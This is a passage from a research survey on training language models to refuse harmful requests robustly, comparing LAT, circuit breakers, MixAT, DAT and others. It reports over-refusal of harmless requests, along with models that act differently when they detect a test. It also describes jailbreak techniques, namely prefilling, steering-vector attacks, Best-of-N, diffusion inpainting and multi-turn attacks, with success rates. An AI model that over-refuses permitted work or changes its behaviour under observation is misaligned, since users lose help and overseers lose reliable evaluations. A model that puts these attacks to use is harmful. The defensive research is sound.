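Text and steering attacks differ most clearly in their results on a version of Llama-3 8B trained with LAT. Mishra and colleagues tested this model and six others on 572 harmful requests. Their text attack, "Here", is a one-word form of prefilling. The table shows attack success rates for four of the models.

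| Model | No attack | "Here" attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3 8B with LAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase, which probably makes the success rates too high. Still, the steering result for the LAT model matches Xie and colleagues' result, so the weakness is probably real.

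LAT trains on states that no prompt produces. Here it protected the model from a text attack but not from steering, which changes the hidden states directly. This may be because LAT limits the size of each change it trains on, while steering can move a state much further. Training against steering itself can help, as it did with DeepRefusal.

This one model shows that success with steering doesn't guarantee success with text. Steering tests may still help predict text attacks, since both attacks worked at least 77% of the time on the other six models. The 0% result applies only to the opening "Here". Rewording and longer prefilled openings still sometimes worked when Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on Llama-3. Larger comparisons are needed to measure how well tampering predicts text attacks.

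### Near misses and other routes

A developer cares whether the model gives a harmful answer, regardless of its exact hidden state. A prompt could lead to that answer from a state near the steered one or from an entirely different state. The theorems rule out neither possibility, and Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close prompts can get to steered states for future work.

The refusal score from the earlier example shows why closeness matters. The vector $w = (3, 4)$ has length 5, and the model complies when the score is negative. If steering lowers the score to $-10$, the steered state is $10/5 = 2$ away from the boundary, so the model complies at every point within distance 2 of the steered state. The theorem rules out only prompts that land exactly on the steered state. Any prompt that lands elsewhere within that distance would be a jailbreak.

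A prompt might fail an exact match even with its own state, because processing several prompts together can introduce small numerical differences. Mishra and colleagues therefore had to accept near matches when they ran SipIt in batches.

*GenCtrl* (2026), a toolkit for measuring how far users can control generative models, tests whether a prompt can bring a model's output close enough to a target. It uses samples to estimate which outputs prompts can reach, and finds that current models are seldom fully controllable even on simple tasks. This supports the idea that some states are out of prompts' reach, although the toolkit measures outputs rather than hidden states.

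Other work compares prompting and steering directly. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a prompt's effect as a change to the hidden states of later tokens, then looks for simpler functions that imitate it. Prompting is therefore a kind of steering in which the added vector can differ at every token and layer. Mishra's theorems concern the reverse problem of finding a prompt that has exactly the same effect as a fixed vector. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) derives a formula for the difference between a prompt's update and a steering update in an attention layer. The formula gives the size of any mismatch as well as the condition for an exact match.

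A steered state's distance from natural ones also seems to affect the model's behaviour. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares two ways of steering models on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving states in a straight line took them far from the region natural states occupy, while moving them along a surface fitted to natural states gave outputs more like an unsteered model's. Both methods can produce states that match no prompt, so the strict definition doesn't distinguish between them, even though the difference matters in practice.

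Mishra and colleagues also use their result against *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), which treats steering and examples in a prompt as two ways of changing a model's belief in a concept, with steering shifting the initial belief and examples adding evidence. The theorem shows that the two don't produce identical states, but the account's predictions about behaviour could still be correct even if the states differ.

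Steering can sometimes show what a model would do in ordinary use. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to behave differently when it detects a test. Adding a steering vector during the test made it act as it would in deployment. Almost certainly no prompt would produce the steered states, but users would have seen the same behaviour without any steering.

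The theorem doesn't undermine the argument for LAT either, because a disturbed state can stand in for prompts that produce nearby states even if no prompt produces that exact state.

### Continuous inputs can reach every state

Which states are reachable also depends on what an attacker can feed the model. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that in standard transformers, every sequence of hidden states has some sequence of input vectors that produces it, if the input can include vectors that belong to no token.

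Each part of such a transformer normalises its input $x$, computes something from the normalised version, and adds the result to $x$:

$$g(x) = f(N(x)) + x$$

Normalisation limits the size of $N(x)$, so it also limits how much $f$ can add. For example, if there is only one coordinate and $f$ always adds something between $-2$ and $2$, the output is at most 10 when $x = 8$ and at least 10 when $x = 12$. The output changes continuously, so it must equal 10 for some $x$ from 8 to 12. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to any number of coordinates. Since each part can reach every state, the whole stack can too.

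It follows that for any steered state, some sequence of input vectors reproduces it exactly. This holds for almost all possible weights, so we can't expect safety training to change it. Jiang and Haghtalab found continuous inputs that made the last layer of OpenAI's old GPT-2 model decode to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which the model couldn't have seen in training.

This doesn't contradict Mishra's theorem, because tokens provide only a fixed list of starting vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab say their result doesn't directly apply to prompts. They prove only that a suitable input exists, and it may be hard to find or very unlike normal input. An attacker who has to specify the whole output also learns nothing new from that output, though forcing only the opening of an answer may be enough to make the model write the rest.

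### What models do in off-prompt states

Off-prompt states matter for safety because models in them can give coherent harmful answers, not just nonsense, which would pose little danger. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Rogue Scalpel*. They steered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 1,000 random directions each and tested them on 100 harmful requests. Another language model judged the answers and counted nonsense as safe.

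Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. Random steering raised compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. Llama-3.1 8B complied 4.6% of the time on average. Its rate was 13% for requests involving fraud or deception, but 0.1% for sexual content.

These disturbances were large. The vector added to Llama's states was 75% as long as an average state. Because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the state, adding it turned the state by about 37 degrees. Llama's score on a general knowledge test still fell by less than 1%, so the model remained capable enough for a harmful answer to be useful.

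Random steering was most effective in the early and middle layers, which suggests that it interferes with how the model forms the decision to refuse. It probably doesn't suppress the refusal direction directly, because a random vector barely moves a state along any one direction. If so, training a model to withstand removal of the refusal direction may not protect it from random steering. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test models trained this way.

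They also steered Llama with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states into many directions, each ideally representing one concept. Of 1,000 features, 817 caused Llama to give a harmful answer to at least one request. The most effective features represented harmless concepts, such as verbs that express possibility. No feature worked on more than 35 of the 100 requests, and a feature's success in one category of harm did little to predict its success in another. So a developer can't reliably screen features with a few test requests.

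Combining 20 random vectors that had worked on a single request raised compliance with the other requests from 5.7% to 63.4% in Falcon3 7B. In Llama-3.1 70B, compliance reached 50.4%, about twice the rate for random vectors. The combination was less effective than random steering on Qwen2.5 32B.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (October 2026), Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues proposed that models stay coherent after such large changes because later layers move disturbed states back towards natural ones. They call the regions that attract states "basins". To find them, they rotated a hidden state in different directions without changing its length, passed the rotated versions through several layers, and measured whether nearby versions spread apart or came closer together.

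In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Finlayson and colleagues found that natural states lay in basins where the layers reduced small differences. They also created artificial states with the same average and the same correlations between coordinates as natural ones. At many layers the artificial states shrank while natural states usually grew, but after more layers the artificial states began to grow at a similar rate. The researchers interpret this as error correction, though a similar growth rate is only indirect evidence that the artificial states have become natural.

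Researchers found two basins along the refusal direction in Llama-3 8B Instruct, one for refusals and one for compliant answers. When they moved a single token's state into the refusal basin, the model refused to explain why the sky is blue. The rest of its answer stayed mostly in the refusal basin without further steering.

Error correction may therefore make steering attacks more dangerous. If an attacker pushes a state across the boundary from refusal to compliance, later layers could move it towards natural compliant states rather than back towards refusal. The model would then write a fluent harmful answer from a state that no prompt had produced. This is still a hypothesis for harmful requests, because the published example steered a harmless request into refusal and the paper doesn't measure attack success.

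A test with languages provides better evidence that the basins affect behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues steered English text towards Chinese, adjusting the strength for each state so that it landed in the Chinese basin. On unfamiliar text, the model's most probable next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. The improvement is small, but it is consistent with steering working by moving states between basins.

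### Who can reach these states

Anyone who has a model's weights can edit its hidden states, so the LAT-trained Llama's resistance to the "Here" attack is little protection against such a user. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes an attack that targets people who steer models, using their steering vectors to attack the model's refusal. The attack was tested on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Preparing it requires the model's weights, so it doesn't apply to models that companies offer only as a closed service.

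Some companies let customers steer a model without giving them its weights. Korznikov and colleagues used a public service from Goodfire, an interpretability company, to steer Llama-3.1 8B with a feature for "brand identity". With the service's default settings, the steered model complied with both harmful requests they present as main examples. A customer who only wanted to change the model's writing style could accidentally weaken its refusals in the same way.

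Developers also create internal states that no prompt produces during safety tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less aware that it was being tested. This sometimes increased misaligned responses. Mishra and colleagues cite a misaligned response rate of 8% under one steering vector, compared with almost zero in standard tests. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that steering test awareness affected how readily models complied with harmful requests.

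Such an increase may occur because the model behaves better when it recognises a test, or because steering damaged its safety training, as random vectors did in Korznikov's experiments. Anthropic also tested random vectors as controls, which helps to tell these explanations apart. If the first explanation is right, the result matters to ordinary users even though they can't steer the model.

Compression can produce new states without deliberate steering. Developers often store a model's weights or hidden states with fewer bits to save memory, and the same prompt then gives slightly different states. Compression also weakens the theorem, because rounding leaves only a finite number of possible states, so different prompts can produce the same one. In tests on Llama-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no identical states for different prompts when storing hidden states with 8 bits, but a small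 number with 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they compressed only the weights, even to 4 bits. Mishra and colleagues still couldn't match steered states to prompts in a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2 1B. None of these experiments measured whether compression makes refusal less reliable.

Images give ordinary users the most direct route to internal states that text prompts may not produce. A model that accepts images turns them into vectors that don't have to match the embedding of any token. To test representation rerouting, Zou and colleagues optimised images that nearly always worked as attacks on the undefended model, but they didn't check whether text could have produced the same hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open whether their theorem extends to models that process images.

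A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, each usually with 256 possible levels. The number of such pictures is finite, like the number of prompts, so some hidden states would still be out of reach. But an attacker can adjust a picture in very small steps, which makes it much easier to get close to a chosen state. A company that accepts images therefore can't dismiss states that no prompt produces just because it keeps its weights private.

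## How far each method's protection carries over to unseen attacks

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, because each group chooses its own requests, attack settings and graders. For example, three groups ran GCG, which searches for an adversarial string, on the LAT-trained Llama-3 8B that Sheshadri and colleagues released. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) measured a success rate of 0% on 40 requests in *MixAT*, Hu and colleagues measured 9%, and Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) measured 20% in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*. Many of the gaps between methods are smaller than this 20-point spread, so they mean little unless one group has run the same attacks on every model.

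### Five attacks on the same models

Hu and colleagues did this with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used three attacks that rely on many attempts. Best-of-N makes 1,000 altered copies of each request by randomly shuffling letters within words and changing capitals and other characters. The direct attack samples 1,000 answers to the unaltered request. Inpainting uses 1,024 prompts that a diffusion model wrote to fit harmful answers. The table gives the share of requests for which each attack got at least one harmful answer. MixAT, explained below, combines rewording with disturbed embeddings, and the version here was also trained on GCG strings.

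| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Disturbed embeddings (CAT) | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts alone | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
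| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% |
| Disturbed embeddings (CAT) | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% |
| MixAT | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% |

In the last column, a request counts as broken if at least one of the five attacks worked on it. If five attacks each succeed on 20 of 100 requests, their average success rate is 20%, but an attacker who tries all five could get anywhere from 20 harmful answers, if they all break the same requests, to 100, if each breaks different ones.

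On Llama, average attack success rates understate the differences between methods. The five attacks average 21% against CAT, 17% against MixAT and 10% against DAT, but an attacker who tried all five would have broken 88%, 77% and 36% of the requests. For CAT, LAT and MixAT, the last column equals the inpainting column, so inpainting broke every request that any other attack broke. Circuit breakers had a second weakness, to Best-of-N, which fits the finding by Simko and colleagues that they redirect hidden states less when the text has random capitals or is in another language.

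The number of attempts matters a great deal in these figures. If each attempt works with probability $\alpha$, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent attempts works is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^N$$

With $\alpha = 0.1\%$, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 2% over 20 attempts and 63% over 1,000. PAIR had only 20 steps per request, which partly explains its low success rates.

Lüdke and colleagues used 2,000 inpainting prompts per request and broke the LAT model on 98% of requests. If all requests were equally hard, that would take a success rate of only 0.2% per prompt. A model that refuses nearly every prompt can therefore still fail on nearly every request. Refusing this often offers little protection if attackers can run the model themselves. On a service that closes accounts after 5% of failed attempts, as in the earlier example, an attacker would have only about a 4% chance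 of success before losing the account.

### Whether DAT had an advantage

DAT did best on a test that its developers designed. Three of DAT's five authors had helped write the paper that introduced inpainting. Inpainting resembles DAT's training prompts, and LLaDA 8B is the only diffusion model that Hu and colleagues list. The other methods' training had not included this style of attack.

The remaining columns are a fairer test of unseen attacks, and DAT has no lead there. Without inpainting, each model's any-attack rate must lie between its highest single rate and the sum of its four rates. On Llama, the range is 4 to 10% for MixAT, 8 to 18% for DAT, 13 to 17% for CAT and 15 to 25% for LAT. On Qwen, it is 5 to 7% for MixAT and 5 to 8% for DAT. With 100 requests, differences of a few points could easily be chance. DAT is about as good as the best earlier methods on these four attacks and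 much better on inpainting, the attack it trained for.

The comparison with CAT is otherwise fairly careful. Two of DAT's authors had also developed CAT, and Hu and colleagues report tuning the training settings on CAT before using them for DAT, although the final Llama runs differ in learning rate and batch size. The LAT, circuit-breaker and MixAT models were published by other groups and trained on other data, so differences between them and DAT reflect both the method and the data.

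A stronger test would attack DAT with prompts from a different diffusion model. Lüdke and colleagues found that inpainting worked better against the most robust models when the diffusion model had trained on more text. A better diffusion model might therefore produce prompts that DAT's training missed.

### Rewording and disturbance together

The case for combining two kinds of training doesn't rest on DAT alone. Dékány and colleagues had reached a similar design a year earlier. MixAT first rewords a harmful request $x$, then lets an adversary disturb the embeddings of the reworded version $x'$:

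$$x' + \delta, \qquad x' \in R(x),\quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

Here $R(x)$ is the set of rewordings that a language model writes using 40 persuasion strategies. Half of the training batches use rewordings and half use the plain request. In the earlier refusal-margin example, a request at distance 3 lay outside the ball of radius 1 around the training request. MixAT adds a ball around such a request if one of the 40 strategies produces it.

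They tested Llama-3 8B with seven attacks on 40 requests. PAP, in the table, is the persuasion attack that supplies MixAT's rewordings.

| Training of Llama-3 8B | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Any of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Disturbed embeddings (CAT) | 30.0% | 70.0% | 7.5% | 82.5% |
| Rewordings alone | 2.5% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 70.0% |
| Rewordings or disturbances, in separate batches | 10.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 37.5% |
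| Disturbances around rewordings (MixAT) | 0.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| MixAT with GCG strings added | 0.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% |

Disturbing the embeddings stopped most GCG attacks but didn't stop PAIR, which rewords requests. Training on rewordings worked against PAIR but not GCG. Hu's test of diffusion prompts without disturbances, described earlier, gave a similar result, so two groups have now found that varied text and disturbed embeddings cover different failures. This finding is better supported than either group's ranking of methods because it doesn't depend on which group's method is best.

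The any-attack rate for the same published model also varies widely with the list of attacks. MixAT with GCG strings failed on 15% of requests in its developers' test. Hu and colleagues measured 77%, nearly all of it due to inpainting, which the developers had not included. Lüdke and colleagues used more inpainting prompts and measured 88%.

Dékány and colleagues had trouble reproducing earlier work. At least one attack succeeded on 40.0% of requests to the released LAT model, but on 67.5% of requests to a version they trained with the public code. They also found that this rate rose from 25.0% to 52.5% for MixAT on Llama when they trained it on attacks made in advance against the original model instead of new attacks made during training. DAT chooses its prompts in advance in this way, though it computes new disturbances throughout training, so refreshing the prompts as well might improve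 it.

### Seven attacks without inpainting

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a third group, compares DAT with methods that target the refusal direction. It tests LAT, ReFAT, DeepRefusal and DAT on three models against seven attacks, none of them inpainting. The results are average StrongREJECT scores, which aren't success rates because they give partial credit for partly harmful answers. The scores below are averaged over the seven attacks, on a scale of 0 to 100.

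| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 15.7 | 50.8 |
| LAT | 10.2 | 6.6 | 12.7 |
| ReFAT | 8.9 | 7.2 | 12.1 |
| DeepRefusal | 9.0 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| DAT | 8.7 | 6.3 | 10.9 |
| Chen's method | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

DAT slightly outperforms the three other established methods on every model, which agrees with Hu's results in every column except inpainting. Disturbing only the refusal direction works about as well here as searching the whole ball, which supports the argument for ReFAT and DeepRefusal.

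All four methods' protection carried over fairly well to requests translated into other languages, but hardly at all to requests disguised as coding tasks. The score for CodeChameleon, the coding attack, fell only from 22.3 to about 19 on Llama. On Mistral, which had the highest score for translated requests, training lowered that score from 34.5 to between 10 and 11.

Chen and colleagues think this is because existing adversaries always cause the same kind of failure, a straightforward harmful answer. Their adversary has no target answer. It adds 64 different vectors at layer 10 and adjusts them to make the resulting shifts at layer 20 large and unlike one another, as measured by the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Two shifts of length 3 and 4 have a nuclear norm of $3 + 4 = 7$ if they are perpendicular, but only $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ if they point the same way. Some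 of the vectors made the model answer in code, others in another language or in the voice of a character. Training against them lowered the CodeChameleon score on Llama to 8.3, even though the harmful requests in the training data were plain.

To test whether variety explains the improvement, the developers generated 512 vectors and trained a model on only the 64 most dissimilar. It resisted attacks as well as a model trained on all 512. But in another experiment the benefit of adding vectors had mostly levelled off by 64, so 64 vectors may have been enough regardless of variety. A comparison with 64 similar vectors would help show whether variety matters. The best-performing method was again the developers' own, and the results have no any-attack column, so its low averages could hide a gap like the one inpainting exposed in MixAT.

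### Long conversations

Every attack so far fits into one message, but people can also lead a model towards a harmful answer over several turns. Circuit breakers gave little protection against this in the Crescendo test described earlier. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran 20 automated attacks for each of ten harmful aims, with up to ten turns per attack. The attacks succeeded only slightly less often against Llama-3 8B with circuit breakers than against the original model.

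The number of turns may not matter in itself. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put a whole conversation into a single user message, the model's hidden states for the final answer looked nearly the same, and the attack usually still worked. The earlier text seems to make the last request look harmless, whether or not the model wrote any of it. An attacker would have to write the model's earlier answers, so this isn't a practical shortcut.

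Newer benchmarks also find that conversations are harder to defend than single prompts. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared the two using the same harmful aims and found that the gap in attack success widened as the number of turns increased. *MT-JailBench* (2026) kept the number of turns and retries the same across attacks and found that success rates changed substantially with the judge, because judges differ on whether partial progress counts as success. Bullwinkel and colleagues had the same difficulty with their automatic judges, so the 54.2% attack success rate given earlier for circuit breakers is approximate.

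The comparisons that favour MixAT, DAT and Chen's method used only single messages. Their results may not carry over to long conversations, after which a harmful answer can come from different hidden states. DAT might do better there than circuit breakers because it trains on many contexts for the same answer, but each of those contexts is a single prompt.

### Whether tampering predicts failures on text

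Testing with text finds only the failures that somebody searches for. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) propose stress-testing language models by changing their hidden states or weights, much as engineers test buildings under heavier loads than they expect in use. According to Mishra's theorem, such changes almost never produce exactly the states that prompts do. A tampering test could still be useful if models that do badly on it also tend to do badly when tested with text.

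Researchers trained Llama-3 8B with eight methods to forget hazardous biology, saved eight versions from each method, and added one published model, for 65 in all. They tested each model against five text attacks and six kinds of tampering. Two of the six disturbed embeddings or a hidden layer, one deleted 15% of the weights, and three fine-tuned the model. They measured an attack's success by how much it raised the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test.

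The results form a table with 65 rows and 11 columns. If one attack always worked exactly twice as well as another, a single number per model would account for both columns. Principal component analysis finds the few such numbers that best reproduce a table. Three numbers per model explained 89% of the variation, so the attacks seem to exploit related weaknesses.

Attacks on embeddings and hidden states, deleting weights, and fine-tuning on unrelated text all tended to succeed on the same models as the best text attack. Fine-tuning on biology papers was usually the strongest attack. The better of two such attacks did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models.

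These results are weaker evidence than 65 independent versions would provide, because eight versions from one training run resemble each other. For this reason, Che and colleagues don't treat their p-values as formal tests. Early versions had also forgotten little, so no attack could recover much from them, which alone would produce some correlation. Che and colleagues gave those versions less weight, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

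Fine-tuning also gives a very loose upper limit on what text attacks can do. The best model trained with representation rerouting scored 26% on the biology test, about what guessing would give, compared with 70% for the original Llama. Text attacks raised its score to at most 28%, and tampering to 66%. A model trained with another method, TAR, reached 29% under text attacks and only 36% under tampering, though it had lost much of its fluency. Since the two models were almost equally robust to text attacks but differed by 30 points under tampering, a high score after fine-tuning is little evidence about text attacks. A low score would be reassuring about them as well.

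Colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran a private text attack that most of the team couldn't inspect, to imitate attacks that a developer hasn't seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Tampering results correlated less strongly with this attack's success. Deleting weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text still clearly predicted it, but disturbing hidden states did not, which weakens the case for using latent attacks as a general warning sign. Adding tampering results to results from other text attacks improved predictions of the worst text attack, raising the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83 in one comparison, but it didn't consistently improve predictions of average success.

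Refusal differs from forgetting because a refusing model still has the knowledge it withholds. Che and colleagues repeated the tests on nine published versions of Llama-3 8B, including one with LAT, one with circuit breakers and one trained to comply with everything. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and that of text attacks. Fine-tuning was stronger than the best text attack on every model except the one trained to comply, which had little refusal left to remove. Three components explained 96% of the variation, but this is less impressive than the 89% because nine models can differ in at most eight independent ways.

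One text attack, a private multi-turn attack called Cascade from the company Haize Labs, did tend to succeed on the models that were most vulnerable to tampering. Tampering may predict failures in long conversations better than failures on single prompts, but nine models are too few to tell.

### Model sizes and frontier systems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Hu's comparison used models of 8 and 14 billion, Chen's used models of 7 and 8 billion, and the tests of tampering and circuit breakers used only versions of Llama-3 8B. Dékány and colleagues trained the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, using CAT and MixAT, and a 14-billion-parameter model using LAT.

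| Model | Original | CAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 90.0% | 82.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100.0% | 92.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100.0% | 82.5% | 7.5% |

These are any-attack rates across seven attacks, none of which was inpainting. MixAT's rate falls as the models get larger, while CAT's shows no trend. With 40 requests per model, MixAT's fall from 15.0% to 7.5% represents three requests. The results suggest that MixAT still works at 32 billion parameters, but they are too few to establish that it gets better with size.

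Inpainting can also work against much larger models. Lüdke and colleagues sent their prompts to OpenAI's then-new GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning. With 100 prompts per request, they got a harmful answer to 53% of requests, compared with 13% for Best-of-N and 4% for GCG strings made on a small Llama model. GPT-5 is now well out of date, and the experiment doesn't compare training methods, but it suggests that the gap in ordinary-looking prompts wasn't limited to small models.

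Among the works discussed so far, OpenAI's report on GPT-Red is the only detailed account from a frontier developer of any method compared here. It covers training on wider text and mostly concerns prompt injection, so it can't show whether disturbing or redirecting hidden states would help a frontier-scale model refuse harmful requests.

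## What wider refusal costs in capability and helpfulness

Training a model to refuse more widely takes computing power, and it may also reduce the model's knowledge and skill or make it refuse harmless requests. A method can do little harm to knowledge and skill but still cause many more refusals, so test scores alone can make the harm look small. After DAT, Llama-3 8B resisted attacks much better and its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, but it refused 134 of 250 harmless requests, up from 85.

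### Small losses of skill, large losses of helpfulness

The table compares the first two drawbacks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, and ARC-Challenge is a multiple-choice science test. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to open-ended questions, and the table gives these grades out of 10. Open LLM is the average score on six tests, including MMLU.

Each group measured refusal of harmless requests differently. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones. Zou and colleagues took 500 real requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Hu and colleagues used XSTest's 250 harmless requests, which contain alarming words.

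| Tested by | Model and training | MMLU | Other tests of skill | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama-3 8B, original | 63.8% | MT-Bench 8.39 | 0.0% |
| | Refusal training | 63.9% | MT-Bench 8.36 | 0.0% |
| | LAT with disturbed embeddings | 61.3% | MT-Bench 8.29 | 0.2% |
| Zou and colleagues | Mistral 7B, original | 59.1% | MT-Bench 7.60, Open LLM 65.4 | 2.0% |
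| | R2D2 | 61.3% | MT-Bench 6.00, Open LLM 61.2 | 10.6% |
| | Circuit breakers | 58.9% | MT-Bench 7.53, Open LLM 65.4 | 3.4% |
| | Llama-3 8B, original | 65.6% | MT-Bench 8.05, Open LLM 68.8 | 2.2% |
| | Circuit breakers | 65.0% | MT-Bench 8.00, Open LLM 68.3 | 6.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3 8B, original | 63.8% | ARC-Challenge 53.0% | 34.0% |
| | CAT | 63.7% | ARC-Challenge 52.0% | 53.6% |
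| | LAT | 61.9% | ARC-Challenge 48.5% | 55.6% |
| | Circuit breakers (trained on XSTest) | 63.6% | ARC-Challenge 53.3% | 32.8% |
| | MixAT | 61.2% | ARC-Challenge 51.3% | 54.4% |
| | Diffusion prompts alone | 64.4% | ARC-Challenge 53.6% | 46.4% |
| | DAT | 63.9% | ARC-Challenge 52.1% | 53.6% |
| | Qwen2.5 14B, original | 78.9% | ARC-Challenge 61.9% | 25.2% |
| | CAT | 78.7% | ARC-Challenge 60.7% | 45.6% |
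| | MixAT | 77.8% | ARC-Challenge 61.9% | 61.2% |
| | DAT | 77.3% | ARC-Challenge 58.4% | 53.6% |

In Hu's tests on Llama, no method changed the MMLU score by more than 2.6 points, but most raised refusals of harmless requests by about 20 points. Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern with OR-Bench, another set of harmless requests that look harmful. MMLU scores stayed between 61% and 63% for every method they tried on Llama-3 8B. However, the model refused 10.0% of the harmless requests before training, 18.6% after plain refusal training, 29.2% after ReFAT and 44.6% after targeted LAT.

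MMLU's scoring method helps explain the difference. Yi and colleagues take the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the model never writes a reply in which it could refuse. Few exam questions sound dangerous, either. Training also explicitly preserves the model's behaviour on the retain set, which is mostly ordinary text.

An average can also hide a large loss in one skill. R2D2 averaged 4.2 points lower than the original Mistral on the Open LLM benchmarks, although its MMLU score was higher. Most of the gap came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. R2D2 scored 45.5 on it, and the original Mistral scored 66.8. Apart from adversarial training, R2D2 had received only supervised fine-tuning, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference.

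Most users would seldom notice the extra refusals. Llama-3 refused 31 of the 500 WildChat requests with circuit breakers and 11 without them. Someone who writes crime novels or teaches toxicology would be refused much more often. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) compared 21 open models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* and found that refusal rates also vary with the group a prompt mentions. Llama-3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. Llama-3 8B refused to reply to a message expressing pride in being Jewish.

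Training compute is a smaller problem for most of these methods. Sheshadri and colleagues finished every run in under 12 hours, using eight GPUs for R2D2 and one for the others. DAT also needs compute before training begins. In Hu's experiments, this meant generating 100,000 candidate prompts, running them on the target model and grading the answers. A developer does this only once per model, while over-refusal affects users for as long as the model is in service.

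### Why over-refusal figures disagree

The original Llama-3 8B refused 34.0% of XSTest's harmless requests in Hu's test, 5.2% in *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) and 4.2% in Al Hasan and Biswas's comparison. One likely cause of this spread is the method used to grade responses. Nguyen and colleagues compared a search for stock refusal phrases with LlamaGuard-3, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. LlamaGuard-3 usually gave lower over-refusal rates for their fine-tuned models, because a needless refusal still counts as safe text.

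The measured refusal rate also depends on which harmless requests are used. LAT-trained Llama-3 refused 0.2% of them in Sheshadri's test but 55.6% in Hu's, which used XSTest. Sheshadri's requests resembled harmful ones in style, while XSTest's often resemble them in vocabulary, which seems to make them much harder for the model to tell apart from harmful ones.

Circuit breakers do not appear to increase over-refusal on XSTest, but their retain set included XSTest. As Hu and colleagues point out, the score probably measures how well the model learned those examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) also trains on XSTest prompts and treats XSTest as a test on familiar data.

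Circuit breakers still do better on other tests. Yi and colleagues measured a 13.3% refusal rate for them on OR-Bench, far below the rates for LAT and ReFAT. Their grader sorted replies into direct refusals, indirect refusals and answers, so it may have counted some garbled text as answers. Zou's WildChat test also checked for improbable text, so its rise in refusals from 2.2% to 6.2% is a better estimate of the lost helpfulness, at least for everyday requests.

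XSTest is now so easy that it no longer distinguishes between leading models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The models wrote refusals to only 0.4 to 2.8% of XSTest's harmless requests, but to 15.2 to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder set.

A separate input classifier blocked 17.4% of OR-Bench's hardest prompts before Opus 5 could answer, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal. A developer who relies on input classifiers instead of wider training can still refuse many harmless requests.

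Wider refusal can make a model much less helpful in specialised work. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign biology research prompts in 91.7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%. These rates come from only 12 prompts, each tried five times, and they depend on how researchers frame the prompts. Across the whole benchmark, one change of framing raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7%.

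### How harmless requests get caught

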